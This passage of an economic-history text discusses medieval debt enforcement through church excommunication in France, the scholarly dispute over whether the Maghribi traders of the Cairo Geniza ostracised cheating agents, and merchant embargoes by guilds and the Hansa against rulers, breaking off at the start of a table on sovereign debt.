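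Lange estimates that excommunication affected between 6.5 and 24 per cent of households in the large right-bank parishes over the thirteen years. No census exists for the period, so he assumed that households averaged four people and that the parishes had a third of their 1767 population. If they had a sixth, which would match the growth of Paris as a whole, the range rises to between 13.5 and 48 per cent. These were also war years, and the English held Paris until 1436. The estimate is good evidence that excommunication was common, but it is too imprecise to compare with other towns.

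Larger debts went to the Châtelet, the lowest royal court in Paris. Of the debts that creditors pursued there, 71 per cent were above 50 sous and nearly half were above 100. The Châtelet could imprison debtors, and creditors often had them held for a day or two, but this cost 2 sous 8 deniers, eight times as much as a church summons. The court also expected formal documents. In 1488–9, four-fifths of its imprisonments for debt concerned debts under its own seal. It was therefore of little use to a baker who was owed 5 sous and had no document to prove it.

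### Did anyone really shun the debtors?

The Corbie letters record what a court could order, but they are poor evidence of how often it issued the later letters or whether the neighbours obeyed. Church lawyers distinguished minor excommunication, which cut a person off from the sacraments, from major excommunication, which also cut him off from other Christians. The clergy could enforce minor excommunication by themselves, but major excommunication depended on neighbours, who might have to give up a customer or a workmate over someone else's tavern bill.

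Some excommunicated debtors evidently kept doing business. Jean de la Poterne was a goldsmith and moneychanger who twice served as one of the magistrates of Paris. Creditors and court officers had him excommunicated sixteen times, and only three of these concerned the court's prosecutor or its fines. Lange infers from his position that he was at the centre of a large network of loans and kept his standing throughout, though the register cannot show who refused to lend to him. Still, if all Christians had stopped trading with him, he would not have had disputes with so many creditors.

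At Montivilliers, a young man named Nicolas Lescolier was excommunicated five times between August 1520 and January 1521, at least once over a tavern bill. People may have kept giving him credit after the first excommunication. Or he may have run up all the debts beforehand and his creditors panicked together, in which case the first excommunication served as a public warning.

Strict shunning is hard to believe in some places, because a village could hardly have kept so many excommunicated families from its oven and mill. Around 1450, parishes in coastal Flanders averaged nearly 36 excommunicated parishioners each, in villages of a couple of hundred people at most. In parts of the Dauphiné, up to a quarter of household heads were under excommunication for debt.

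The church could deny a debtor the sacraments without his neighbours' help, but the exclusion was not total. Bishops sometimes granted temporary absolutions so that people could take communion at Easter, the only time most of them had to. Priests commonly absolved the dying. A debtor could wait for that, but he took a risk, because some priests refused.

Nearly all the excommunicates at Montivilliers eventually received absolution. The Paris register records absolution for only 41 per cent, though Lange suspects the low figure is due more to careless clerks than to stubborn debtors. Neither figure measures how long absolution took. The figures are consistent with a penalty that shamed and seriously inconvenienced most debtors but only occasionally became a full boycott.

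### Priests, bishops and their bankers

Excommunication was a stronger threat against the clergy, because an excommunicate could not hold church office. Courts could also suspend a priest from celebrating the sacraments, which were his livelihood. The abbess's court suspended a priest, Jean du Bois, over a debt of 6 livres 12 sous. The man pursuing him had taken over the debt from someone else, so the threat of suspension helped make even a priest's debts transferable.

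A bishop had more to lose from excommunication, but only a superior could excommunicate him, so his creditor needed a more powerful court. This gave an advantage to the large Italian banks that handled money for the papal court. New bishops owed the papacy heavy fees on appointment, and many borrowed to pay them. A papal banker who lent them the money had borrowers whose income depended on staying in good standing with his own client, the pope.

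The Medici of Florence were the best known of these bankers. According to PBS's *God's Bankers*, a popular account, half of the bank's revenue in 1434 came from its Rome "branch", which followed the pope on his travels. *God's Bankers* also reports that people who could not pay the Church dues that the Medici collected faced excommunication. The pope had his own reasons to punish people who defaulted on debts to the Church, so these cases are weak evidence of how often a bank obtained the same penalty for an ordinary loan. But the two kinds of debt were closely connected when a bishop had borrowed to pay the pope. A bishop who cheated the bank risked offending the pope, the only superior who could remove him.

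### The same penalty for usurers

Lenders could face exclusion too. The Church counted interest on a loan as usury, and in 1179 the Third Lateran Council barred notorious usurers from communion and Christian burial. In principle, a creditor who charged interest risked the same punishment as a debtor who did not pay. *Popular Ecclesiology in the Pre-Reformation* argues that until about 1500 people considered an unpaid debt as uncharitable as usury.

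According to a 2022 article, church courts excommunicated debtors because people barely distinguished the community that took the sacraments together from the one that traded together.

In practice the penalty fell mostly on debtors. Lange found that usury rarely came before these courts, and that they never recorded a creditor as charging interest. The standard documents described the money as lent "in a friendly loan". Because the court accepted the creditor's word without question, a lender could hide his interest in the price of a sale. He would then look like any unpaid seller, such as the priest whose buyer owed him 46 sous for a grey horse. The cursing psalm that priests sang against debtors includes a plea for God to let the usurer seize all that the wicked man has. By the sixteenth century, wealthy townsmen at Besançon in eastern France were using the church court to collect loans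 that the historian Lucien Febvre considered usurious.

### When rulers added force

The Church could use little force of its own, so it asked secular rulers to arrest stubborn excommunicates or seize their goods. According to Hathaway and Shapiro, England gave the most help. After a person had remained excommunicated for forty days, a bishop could write to the royal chancery, which ordered the sheriff to imprison him until the Church absolved him. Royal officials did not ask whether the sentence was just. Rulers in the German-speaking lands were also receptive to the Church's requests.

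A nobleman who knew Louis IX of France, who reigned from 1226 to 1270, recalled many years later that the French bishops had asked the king to seize the goods of people who stayed excommunicate for a year and a day. Louis replied that he would do so only if he could first judge whether each sentence was right, but the bishops would not let a layman review their judgments. He pointed out that the count of Brittany had spent seven years excommunicate while he fought his bishops in court, and had finally won his case before the pope. Louis said he would have wronged the count by forcing him to submit after one year.

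The quarrel was about whether rulers should enforce the Church's sentences automatically or rehear each case first. Automatic enforcement meant enforcing the Church's mistakes too, and in debt cases the Church often had not heard the evidence. Rehearing each case in effect made the church court a lower court of the ruler's own. English kings enforced bishops' sentences automatically, so English debtors risked prison as well as exclusion. France is therefore a better place to see what excommunication could do with less help from the state.

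Church courts sometimes helped enforce the judgments of royal courts. Christophe d'Auxerre's creditor had him excommunicated for a debt that the Châtelet, a royal court in Paris, had already recognised. The royal judgment evidently did not guarantee payment, and the creditor thought a spiritual penalty worth adding.

### Why the practice declined

The most familiar explanation for why excommunication lost its force is overuse. In 1446 a parish priest at Varces, in the Dauphiné, protested to his bishop that summonses and excommunications took up most of the mass. One French provincial assembly claimed that most of the population was excommunicated. Hathaway and Shapiro accept that overuse weakened the penalty, but reply that it would weaken any sanction. That seems too hasty, because a fine costs the hundredth offender as much as the first. Shunning becomes harder for the neighbours as more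 people are excommunicated, and offenders feel less shame when half the street shares it.

Resentment also grew. At Pirton in England, in about 1446, twelve men forced a summoner and his clerk to eat the writ of excommunication they had come to serve. Critics accused bishops of running a business. In 1496 the king's attorney told the Parlement of Paris, the highest royal court, that a sergeant near Orléans had caught a man with a basket of blank summonses for use against poor winegrowers. He said the sergeant seized the forms and was himself summoned and excommunicated. Another lawyer put the number of excommunicates at "twelve or fourteen thousand". Both lawyers were arguing against the bishop in a dispute over jurisdiction, so their figures are somewhat suspect, but the blank forms are plausible because Febvre found summoners doing much the same around Besançon.

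Lange suggests that bishops turned to court fees when the income from their lands fell in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. The evidence from their accounts is mixed. At Grenoble, court revenue rose to half of the bishop's income by the mid-fifteenth century and had dropped to 16 per cent by 1497, which fits. But at Rouen, the archbishop's court revenue fell along with his other income, from 10,730 livres in 1378 to 1,175 in 1450. His register of excommunicates brought in 468 livres in 1378 and under 14 in 1450. At Paris in 1494, absolutions supplied about 2 per cent of the archdeacon's income. Fees this small can hardly have driven a prelate's policy, though they may have mattered a good deal to the summoners and clerks who lived on them.

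In Besançon, by contrast, the archbishop of the 1560s drew 4,000 or 5,000 francs a year from the court's seal and about 3,000 from the rest of his diocese. Parish priests reported between 85 and 580 excommunicates in a single parish, and one man, Claude Regnier, had received 32 excommunications. An official inquiry estimated that the legal fees cost the province at least 40,000 francs a year. The archbishop resisted abolition for six years longer than his neighbours, and the practice ended there only in 1572.

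By then creditors elsewhere had mostly stopped using church courts. Lange's later book dates the turn towards secular courts to about 1500, well before Martin Luther's protest of 1517. At Rouen, a royal court for small claims grew as the archbishop's court lost business. In England, borough courts offered a cheap way to collect everyday debts, and the royal courts expanded their remedies for broken promises.

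The French crown then attacked the features that had made the church procedure so cheap. The Ordinance of Villers-Cotterêts of 1539 required summonses to be in writing and to state their cause. It also barred church courts from hearing ordinary claims between lay people. Compliance was slow, particularly in the south. As late as 1609, a church council at Narbonne allowed excommunication for debts of 20 livres or more, a limit that excluded small debts such as a baker's bill.

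The Reformation ended the excommunication of debtors wherever Protestants abolished the old church courts or took this work away from them. It also gave debtors elsewhere an alternative to the Catholic Church. Excommunication deters only people who value what the Church can withhold and cannot get it anywhere else. Lange connects anger over debt cases in the fifteenth-century Dauphiné with the appeal of the Waldensians, a dissenting Christian movement whose preachers offered debtors a route to salvation that their creditors did not control.

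### An abuse or a useful service?

Lange offers two readings of the practice without fully choosing between them. In one, the Church was selling creditors its power over salvation. The smallest debts carried the heaviest threat, since a man risked his soul if he could not pay for bread but only his property if he defaulted on a mortgage. Some debtors gave up everything they owned to obtain absolution. In the Dauphiné, creditors who feared their debtors' curses accused them of witchcraft, so excommunication did not always restore the neighbourly charity it was meant to protect.

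On the other reading, excommunication was a cheap remedy that made small loans possible between people who had no documents and no hope of using a royal court. The Paris register supports this to a degree. Of the roughly 1,300 people and officials who had someone excommunicated, more than three-quarters did so only once, which looks like ordinary people calling in a debt when they were short of money. Only a handful appear often enough to be professional lenders. Jean le Queux appears most often, with 64 excommunications.

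Both readings can be true of the same case, because the procedure kept the creditor's costs low partly by putting the debtor at a disadvantage. The court presumed the debt without a hearing and charged the debtor to lift the excommunication. How much harm this did depended on how many of the claims were honest, which we can't determine from the registers. In a parish where people knew each other's business, a false claim might have damaged the creditor's reputation. At Besançon, where lenders and court staff made a living from the procedure, that deterrent was probably much weaker.

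Later events support the view that the church courts provided a useful service to creditors. English creditors took their unwritten debts to other courts in large numbers. In France, according to Lange, the royal courts that replaced the church courts mainly enforced written obligations, which were expensive to draw up. A French baker with an unpaid bill of 5 sous therefore no longer had a court that would accept his word for the debt.

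## The Maghribi traders and the dispute over whether they ostracised cheats

A merchant who sends goods overseas has a harder problem than a baker with an unpaid bill, because he cannot see what happens to his goods. The best-known study of how merchants dealt with this problem is about the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the Muslim west (Sicily, Spain and North Africa west of Egypt). In the eleventh century they traded across the Mediterranean, from Spain to Constantinople.

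A trader in Cairo could save himself a voyage by having a colleague in Palermo sell his goods there. But the colleague could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, or neglect the goods, or disappear with them. Many of these agents worked without pay under an arrangement historians call "formal friendship", in which two traders in different ports handled each other's goods.

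Nearly everything we know about these traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room attached to a synagogue in Fustat, or Old Cairo. People left discarded writings there if they might contain the name of God, but many ordinary business papers ended up there too. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents written by or about Jewish traders of the period, most of them letters between merchants and their agents.

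### Why a merchant would refuse to hire someone else's cheat

Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the Maghribis kept their agents honest through what he called a coalition. He defined it as a group whose members hired only each other as agents and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. If a known cheat later sent out goods of his own, an agent who robbed him did not count as a cheat, much as a person who killed an outlaw in medieval Iceland faced no penalty.

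Greif set out a mathematical model in 1993 to explain why merchants who had not been cheated would still help ostracise a cheat. He argued that a known cheat costs more to employ. All agents in the model are equally willing to cheat, so a past theft is not evidence of an agent's character. A merchant keeps his agent honest by paying him enough that the post is worth more to him than the goods he could steal. Sometimes the two have to part for reasons beyond their control, such as a bankruptcy or a shift in trade.

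Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 100, his discount factor is 0.9, and he earns nothing without a post. Each period, his post has a one-in-ten chance of ending through no fault of his own. An honest agent then finds another post at once, but everyone expects that nobody will hire a cheat.

- *An agent with a good name* can look forward to a wage in every future period, either from this merchant or from the next one. At a discount factor of 0.9, that income is worth 10 times the wage, so a wage of 10 is enough to keep him honest.
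- *A known cheat* can count on a wage only for as long as this one post lasts, because nobody else will have him. Next period's wage is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, of this period's. The post is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, times the wage, and he needs a wage of 19.

A merchant who turns the cheat away saves 9 per period, so he has reason to do so even if he feels no loyalty to the victim and expects no punishment from other merchants for hiring a cheat.

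The reasoning is circular, as Greif recognised. Merchants avoid a known cheat because he is expensive to employ, but he is expensive because other merchants avoid him. If merchants instead expected each other to ignore an agent's record, a cheat could easily find a new post, and no wage below 100 would keep any agent honest. A known cheat would then cost no more than anyone else, so merchants would have no reason to avoid him. Greif called the first set of expectations "collectivist" and attributed it to the Maghribis. He called the second "individualistic" and attributed it to the merchants of Genoa, who therefore needed courts.

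The incentive to shun a cheat also has limits. If posts lasted for ever, a wage of 10 would keep the known cheat honest too. And a merchant will still hire a cheat who is worth at least 9 more per period to him than another agent, perhaps because the cheat knows a distant market unusually well.

### Five accusations in the letters

Greif's direct evidence that the Maghribis behaved this way is five cases from the letters. The most famous concerns Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling the money of a "Maghribi elder". Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with him. Abun complained to an associate, Hayyim, that Hayyim was ashamed even to receive his letters. In another letter he wrote that nobody in the region would go into a trading venture with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg found that Abun cleared his name but had little success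 in keeping or widening his circle of associates.

Greif (2012) defended his reading of this case at length in *The Maghribi traders*, but one of his footnotes weakens it. He agrees with Gil that the money belonged to a merchant from Sicily who had died in Jerusalem, and the footnote identifies this merchant as Hayyim's father. If so, Hayyim was an injured party, and his coldness was bilateral punishment. The letter about finding no partners is better evidence of a wider boycott.

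In the second case, from about 1040, Ya'qub ibn 'Allan of Fustat accused Yahya ben Musa, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the revenue from a sale. Yahya wrote that people became hostile and that those who owed him money "conspired to keep it". His name later appears on a list of people receiving communal charity. He also reported that the leader of the North African Jews had comforted him by saying that Ya'qub had behaved this way before. Yahya's debtors had evidently acted before anyone established whether he was guilty.

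The other three cases show traders worrying about their reputations, which is weaker evidence of a boycott.

- Samhun ben Da'ud of Qayrawan, in Tunisia, complained that letters condemning him had reached everyone and were ruining his good name.
- Maymun ben Khalfa wrote from Palermo in about 1050 to defend another merchant's agent, adding that the quarrel worried everybody.
- Khalluf ben Musa sold a partner's pepper cheaply and then got a better price for his own. He shared the gain, although the law did not require it and he was planning to do less business with this partner. Greif infers that he was protecting his standing with other traders.

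In two of the five cases, the accused man says that people who had no part in the quarrel turned against him. In both, the only account of the boycott is his own complaint.

### The case against a coalition

Economists have drawn broad lessons from the Maghribi traders, and the World Bank opened its *World Development Report* for 2002 with their example. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) argued in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* that the evidence was too weak to support these lessons. They claimed that "not a single empirical example" showed that a coalition had existed.

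They read each of the five cases differently. In their view, Abun's accusers had spoken in court, and the associate who shunned him was 315 miles away in Alexandria, not in Sicily. The letters about Samhun had reached everyone in Qayrawan, where he lived, but not necessarily anyone else. The agent in Palermo was the merchants' semi-public representative, so the merchants naturally worried about his troubles. Khalluf shared his profit to make it easier to end an unsatisfactory partnership. And Yahya's debtors, they argued, were withholding money owed to his late father's estate, after a power of attorney arrived on another matter.

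Greif answered each of these points. The "court" in Abun's letter translates *majlis*, which can mean any place where people gather, such as a reception hall. A translator had added the word "here" to the sentence about Samhun's letters. Maymun called the agent in Palermo a "respectable elder", which is not an official title. The lawsuit that supposedly showed how hard it was to end Khalluf's partnership came 12 years after he shared the profit, and it concerned the accounts. Yahya was liable for his father's debts, and the power of attorney was part of the same dispute. Greif is more convincing on most of these points, but evidence that traders worried about their reputations does not show that they boycotted cheats.

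Edwards and Ogilvie also had three general objections.

The first objection was that the Maghribis used courts. They could go to a Jewish court, and beyond it to a Muslim judge or the sultan. According to Gil, the Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. One Tunisian merchant had a court certify every letter from his dead partner, in three copies, to prove what the partner had owed him. Gil concluded that, with some exceptions, Maghribi business associations were based on deeds drawn up by a court. Gil was hard for either side to dismiss, because he had supervised Greif's master's thesis and read a draft of the paper by Greif's critics.

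Edwards and Ogilvie's second argument was that Maghribis also worked with outsiders. They entrusted overland shipments to Muslim friends, who could travel on the Jewish Sabbath. A trader in Sicily owned oil in partnership with "some Muslims and Jews". The historian Norman Stillman described the big merchant Ibn 'Awkal as having "a whole army of Jewish and Muslim agents". If agents were honest only because of the coalition, Edwards and Ogilvie argued, nobody should have trusted these outsiders.

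The third was that news travelled slowly and people disputed it. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third brother in Jerusalem a year after he had died. An agent accused of misconduct protested that his principal had believed "unjust words" from base people. Khalluf told his partner that he would never have gone into business with him if he had listened to what people said. Greif thought this showed that Khalluf regretted ignoring the gossip. It also shows that a trader could hear bad reports of a man and still become his partner. The model allows for this if the partner offered enough to cover the extra risk, but each exception gives a would-be cheat less to fear.

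### How often the traders went to law

Greif (2008) replied with figures in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. Less than 1 per cent of the documents' content concerns legal activity of any kind, and much of that was compulsory business unrelated to trade. The papers reflect thousands of agency relations but contain fewer than six court documents that might concern a dispute with an agent. About 75 per cent of agency relations had no legal contract. This last figure comes from Goldberg's research and is hard to reconcile with Gil's remark about deeds.

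In his 2012 reply, Greif checked each of his critics' references. He found at most four lawsuits over agency among Maghribis, all in Jewish courts. His critics had cited one of these, from 1085, 13 times in 16 footnotes, under nine different descriptions. By contrast, about 15 per cent of the letters' content is about how other traders behaved, more than any other subject except the transactions.

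That lawsuit also makes the courts look weak. Yahuda ben Musa of Alexandria formed a partnership in about 1075 with a man who then avoided him for years and sent neither money nor accounts. Yahuda sued only when he heard that the man was in Fustat. Jewish courts struggled to reach people who had moved away, and they awarded neither damages nor interest on late payments. They also did not frighten debtors as the French church courts did. Goldberg found no mention of excommunication in the eleventh-century papers.

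The Muslim authorities had more force, but involving them was dangerous. The trader Abraham ben Saadya sent his brother and his son to Fustat with goods. The brother became the pupil of an alchemist, who fled leaving a large debt. Officials seized the goods and tortured Abraham's son, who then died. The brother later recovered the goods with a bribe, but Abraham had to ask a Jewish court to help him get them back. Greif notes that the brother saw his future in alchemy, which means he had reached his last period as a trader.

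Greif replied that his theory predicts that Maghribis would rarely hire outsiders, not that they never would. An outsider, like a known cheat, does not expect other Maghribis to hire him later, so he has less to lose by cheating and must be paid more to stay honest. By Greif's count, the references that Edwards and Ogilvie gave contain between six and ten Muslim agents and partners, which is under 2 per cent of a sample with at least 550 Maghribi ones. In Genoa between 1155 and 1164, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18 per cent of the value that merchants sent abroad through agents.

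#### What the Geniza leaves out

These counts depend on which papers people put in the Geniza. Edwards and Ogilvie argued that it was meant for papers in Hebrew characters, so records from Muslim courts, which used Arabic script, would mostly have gone elsewhere. The number of lawsuits in the Geniza might therefore be far below the number the traders brought.

Greif answered that legal records are the largest group of documents in the Geniza, and that many papers in Arabic script survived there too. Nahray ben Nissim, the most prominent trader in Fustat, used both Jewish and Muslim courts over estates, but no record shows him suing an agent. Greif also compared long-distance trade with local business in a set of 105 partnership documents. About 35 concern long-distance trade, and these include no clear dispute over agency and at most three trade disputes of any kind. The other 70 concern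 local commerce and industry, and 22 of those reveal a legal dispute. This comparison is his best evidence, because a general shortage of legal papers would have affected both groups.

The same bias is a bigger problem for his figure on outsiders. Ibn 'Awkal employed a scribe to write to his Muslim agents in Arabic script, and their letters to him were less likely to end up in a synagogue's storeroom. The comparison with Genoa is also uneven, because the Genoese evidence comes largely from the ledgers of notaries, whose job was to record contracts. Greif suggests that so many notarised contracts survive because the Genoese relied on courts. He may be right, but merchants' letters and notaries' ledgers would look very different even if the two groups of merchants behaved alike.

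Even a complete archive would not show whether boycotts were rare because the threat of them worked. Greif points out that a small number of lawsuits is consistent both with courts so effective that nobody defied them and with courts that nobody bothered to use. Similarly, five cases of ostracism in 818 documents would be unsurprising if the threat of a boycott worked so well that it was rarely carried out, or if there had never been a coalition. Greif therefore also relies on indirect signs, such as the amount of gossip in the letters and the share of traders who worked both as merchants and as agents. That share was 71 per cent among the Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly, compared with 21 per cent in Genoa. An agent with goods of his own abroad had more to lose from a boycott, as Yahya found when his debtors stopped paying.

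### How each side's position changed

Greif's web page *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* records how his critics' position changed. In 2008 they wrote that the legal system was the Maghribis' main way of enforcing contracts. A 2009 version put the courts "alongside informal mechanisms based on reputation and repeated bilateral interactions". In the journal version, printed in 2012, they wrote that the evidence did not allow "sensible conclusions" about how much the courts mattered, and described them as a last resort.

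Edwards and Ogilvie also came to accept that reputation worked beyond the two parties to a deal. In the version of *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2011) that the journal first published online, they concede that some of the traders formed "a web of trusted business associates" that helped enforce contracts. They still deny that this web was exclusive or had a clear membership, and they find it similar to European merchants' networks. They see no sign that the Maghribis were more collectivist than the Europeans.

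Greif's page attributes three positions to his critics and one to himself. He had said from early on that some disputes reached the courts, but his claim about the group became looser. In 1989 he defined it as a group whose members hired only other members. By 2012 he treated this as a prediction of his theory, with exceptions, and he allowed that the theory's core would hold even if the relevant group was all the Arab Jewish traders and not only the Maghribis. He also rejected the phrase "collective ostracism" as a description of his view, since his theory requires only that each merchant can find out about an agent before hiring him and has reason to avoid a cheat. Much of the disagreement in 2012 was about how each side described the other.

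### Gossip without a closed club

Both sides claimed support from Goldberg, who had read the letters more closely than most of the economists who cite them. Her 2005 dissertation found that traders seldom sought redress through formal legal channels, and that the merchant community handled much of the enforcement, particularly in matters of agency. But she thought that "our associates", the traders' phrase for their own circle, referred to Arab Jewish traders in general. In *Making Reputation Work* (Goldberg 2011), she concluded that the business community collectively used reputation to enforce agreements, though in a "rather different" way from what Greif had proposed. Her next book (Goldberg 2012) describes merchants who used both gossip and legal mechanisms.

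*Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (Bernstein 2019) suggests how a boycott could work without a membership list. Bernstein examined more than 200 of the letters and found tight local clusters of traders, joined by a few ties between trading centres. In such a network, news can spread quickly within each port and reach the others through a few well-connected people. Bernstein argues that this might have supported trade with little or no use of the courts. Like Greif's model, her argument shows only that reputation could have been enough.

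The letters support the claim that a trader accused of cheating could lose business with people he had never harmed, as Abun and Yahya did. By 2012 even the critics accepted that reputation mattered within a wider circle. The claim that a bounded community collectively shunned cheats remains in dispute, and all five cases can be explained without it. A cheat may have lost most of his partners in two or three ports and kept the rest. The letters are too incomplete for us to know whether that loss was enough to deter him.

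The Maghribi traders are poor evidence that reputation made courts unnecessary, since they used the threat of publicity to strengthen their appeals to courts. When Ya'qub asked the court in Fustat to act against Yahya, he had already appealed several times without result. He threatened that if the court failed him again, he would make Yahya's conduct known to Jewish communities "in east and west", and above all in Jerusalem, where nearly every community had representatives.

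## Embargoes and lending cut-offs against rulers

Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily began charging Jewish traders a 10 per cent tariff, although Islamic law set it at 5 per cent. The Maghribi traders had no court that could overrule him, so they sent their goods to Tunisia instead. After a year he withdrew the increase.

Foreign merchants relied on a ruler's promise to protect them, and bankers relied on his promise to repay. He had a reason to break either promise once the goods were in his harbour or he had spent the money, and he controlled the soldiers and courts that might have forced him to keep it. Rulers also suffered when others could not rely on their promises. Edward I of England complained in 1283 that insecurity kept foreign merchants away, "to the detriment of merchants and of the whole kingdom".

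### Why one merchant's departure is not enough

A ruler who lets a merchant come to harm loses that merchant's future business. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that once trade has grown, this loss is too small to protect merchants, so they needed guilds.

Suppose 100 foreign merchants visit a town each year and trade goods worth 10,000 in total. The town collects a tax of 5 per cent, or 500, and spends 200 on protecting them. It can save 2 by leaving one merchant unprotected. If thieves rob him and he never returns, the other merchants take over nearly all his business, so total trade falls by only 1. That costs the town 0.03 a year, or 0.27 in present value at a discount factor of 0.9. If a friend leaves with him, trade falls by 4, but the town still loses only about 1.1.

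In *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a later version of the argument, Greif shows that in a large enough market the threat of leaving fails even if several merchants leave for each one the town cheats. The threat works if all the merchants leave, because the town in the example would then lose 300 a year, a present value of 2,700, and could save at most 200 by protecting nobody.

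For an embargo to work, somebody had to decide when a ruler had broken his promise and tell all the merchants to stay away. This was hard to do informally because news travelled slowly and people could interpret the same agreement differently. A merchant guild had officers who could investigate a complaint and announce an embargo. In Italy, city governments often did this for their own merchants.

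Announcing an embargo may not be enough, because merchants who ignore it can each trade more when others stay away. Suppose 50 merchants ignore the embargo and trade 7,500 in total, or 150 each instead of 100. The town has good reason to treat them well. It could save 3 by leaving one of them unprotected, but his departure would cut trade by about 100 and cost the town about 27.

In theory, merchants would respect an embargo without further penalty if they expected the town to rob anyone who broke it. Greif finds this implausible, since a town desperate for trade would welcome embargo-breakers. He concludes that a guild also needed the power to punish its own members. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, disagree. In their version of the model, guilds have to restrict membership but do not need to punish members who break an embargo.

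Guilds punished merchants who defied them, whether or not they had to. A Flemish rule of 1240 barred such merchants of Ypres and Douai from selling, eating or lodging with the others. Expelled merchants lost the profits from the exclusive trading rights that a guild usually had in its home town. Greif suggests that these profits served as a bond, much like the collateral in Klein and Leffler's model.

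Genoa enforced its embargoes strictly. It banned trade with the Persian city of Tabriz in 1340, after its ruler confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants. Three years later the merchant Tommaso Gentile fell ill in the Pamir mountains on his way to China and took the shortest road home, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted Gentile because illness had forced him to take that route and he had carried no merchandise.

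### The Hansa against Bruges

German merchants abroad had less control over each other. In each foreign city they formed an association called a *Kontor*, which any German merchant could join when he arrived. The Kontor could not punish a merchant once he had gone home, or stop others in Germany from taking his place.

According to Greif's chapter, the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants in Bruges moved their trade to Aardenburg in 1280 to protest their treatment. They returned two years later under a new agreement, but Bruges honoured it only for the Italians and Spaniards, who were better organised. Greif infers that the town had learned that the Kontor, the German merchants' organisation in Bruges, could not by itself keep German merchants away.

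In 1284 a group of German towns stopped exporting grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway, where attackers had plundered a German ship. They stationed ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. According to a chronicler, the famine was so great that the Norwegians had to make amends. Merchants from Bremen refused to join the embargo, so the other towns shut them out of every Kontor. The Germans later used the word *Verhansung* for expelling a town in this way.

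The Germans imposed another embargo on Bruges from 1307 to 1309, this time without other merchants. Bruges gave in and then respected the Germans' charters, and trade in Flanders grew for the next fifty years. This comparison is Greif's best evidence that the merchants' discipline mattered more than their number, because the smaller group won the more lasting concession. But two embargoes 27 years apart can't prove this. Flanders had fought a war with France in between, and Bruges may have had other reasons to want its German customers back.

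By the 1350s the German towns were organising as the Hansa, a league that eventually had about 70 member cities. They wanted Bruges to compensate their merchants for losses in Flanders during the war between England and France. In 1356 the Hansa's first general assembly took control of the Kontor in Bruges, and in 1358 the Hansa imposed an embargo. Any town or merchant who broke it faced permanent exclusion.

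Bruges tried to break the embargo by offering trading privileges to Cologne, which belonged to the Hansa, and to Kampen, which did not. Kampen accepted but Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360. The new privileges were unusually detailed, to leave less room for argument about what Bruges had promised.

Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, stress that this embargo was widely evaded. Merchants from some Hansa towns also smuggled goods into Flanders, and after the embargo the Flemish rulers granted extensive privileges to Kampen and Nuremberg, the main embargo-breakers. Dessí and Ogilvie accept that Flanders still suffered economically. An embargo can evidently do harm despite evasion if enough trade stops, though rewards like these would tempt more towns to break the next one.

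### Protection or monopoly?

Dessí and Ogilvie also reject Greif's account of why guilds existed. Most guilds were associations of local traders and had no dealings with foreign rulers. Even in Paris, the largest city in Europe, the merchants' guild mainly supplied the city itself. Guilds everywhere gave rulers money, cheap loans and military help in exchange for the right to exclude outsiders from trade.

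In their model, this exchange solves a tax problem. A ruler does not know how good trade is in each town, so a tax collector can report a bad year and keep the difference. The collector is too poor to buy the right to the taxes in advance. Merchants are richer, so the ruler can sell them a monopoly and collect the money in advance. He gets more revenue, while consumers pay higher prices and the traders the guild excludes lose their livelihoods.

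Dessí and Ogilvie argue that guilds often made trade more dangerous. Venetian and Genoese merchants fought each other in Acre in 1256–7, and local guilds attacked foreigners who competed with them. Merchants also relied on their home governments for protection. When the ruler of Ceuta seized Genoese goods in 1231, Genoa sent its fleet instead of imposing an embargo.

Against the monopoly theory, Greif points out that foreign rulers welcomed guilds, which would be odd if guilds only raised prices at the rulers' expense. But rulers may have welcomed them because of the payments that Dessí and Ogilvie describe. Greif also cites a 1161 agreement that promised the Genoese security in North Africa. Their trade there had never exceeded 500 lire a year, and it rose to more than 1,000 afterwards. The increase shows that security was valuable, but the parties were political allies, so it is weak evidence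 that the threat of an embargo kept merchants safe.

The two sides agree that guilds had monopoly profits, and Greif accepts that the Hansa later used its power to crush rival traders. Such profits came at the expense of outsiders, but they could have kept members loyal during an embargo, even if the guild had originally wanted them for their own sake.

### Seizing one merchant's goods for another's debt

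A quarrel over a debt could also spread to people who had no part in it. Greif's chapter describes a case from about 1241, when a Fleming at Boston in Lincolnshire complained that an Englishman had not repaid a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, put the lender and five others in the stocks, and beat and robbed the rest.

Medieval towns also used a more orderly form of retaliation called *collective liability*. If a merchant defaulted abroad and his home town would not make him pay, the creditor's town could seize the goods of any other merchant from there. This gave the debtor's town a reason to judge him fairly, because otherwise all its merchants risked losing their goods. The bans at the Champagne fairs used a similar threat, although Edwards and Ogilvie attribute them to state courts.

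The system punished innocent people, who could avoid it by staying away or by lying about where they came from. Greif attributes its decline largely to the growth of towns and trade, which made such lies harder to detect and made each merchant liable for the debts of more strangers. Rulers also gave creditors better remedies against the debtor himself, though these did not help when the debtor was the king. An English statute of 1275 forbade the seizure of one Englishman's goods for another's debt. A 1283 statute let merchants register debts with town officials, who could sell the debtor's goods if he did not pay.

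### Why a king might not repay

A merchant can take next year's goods to another town, but a banker who has already lent to a king can only refuse to lend him more. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that this threat will not make the king repay if he can save abroad, even if his income is uneven and he would otherwise need loans in bad years.

Suppose good and bad years alternate and the interest rate is 10 per cent. At the start of a good year the king owes 1,000, the most that lenders ever allow him. He can keep paying or default and save.

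| | If he keeps paying | If he defaults and saves |
|---|---|---|
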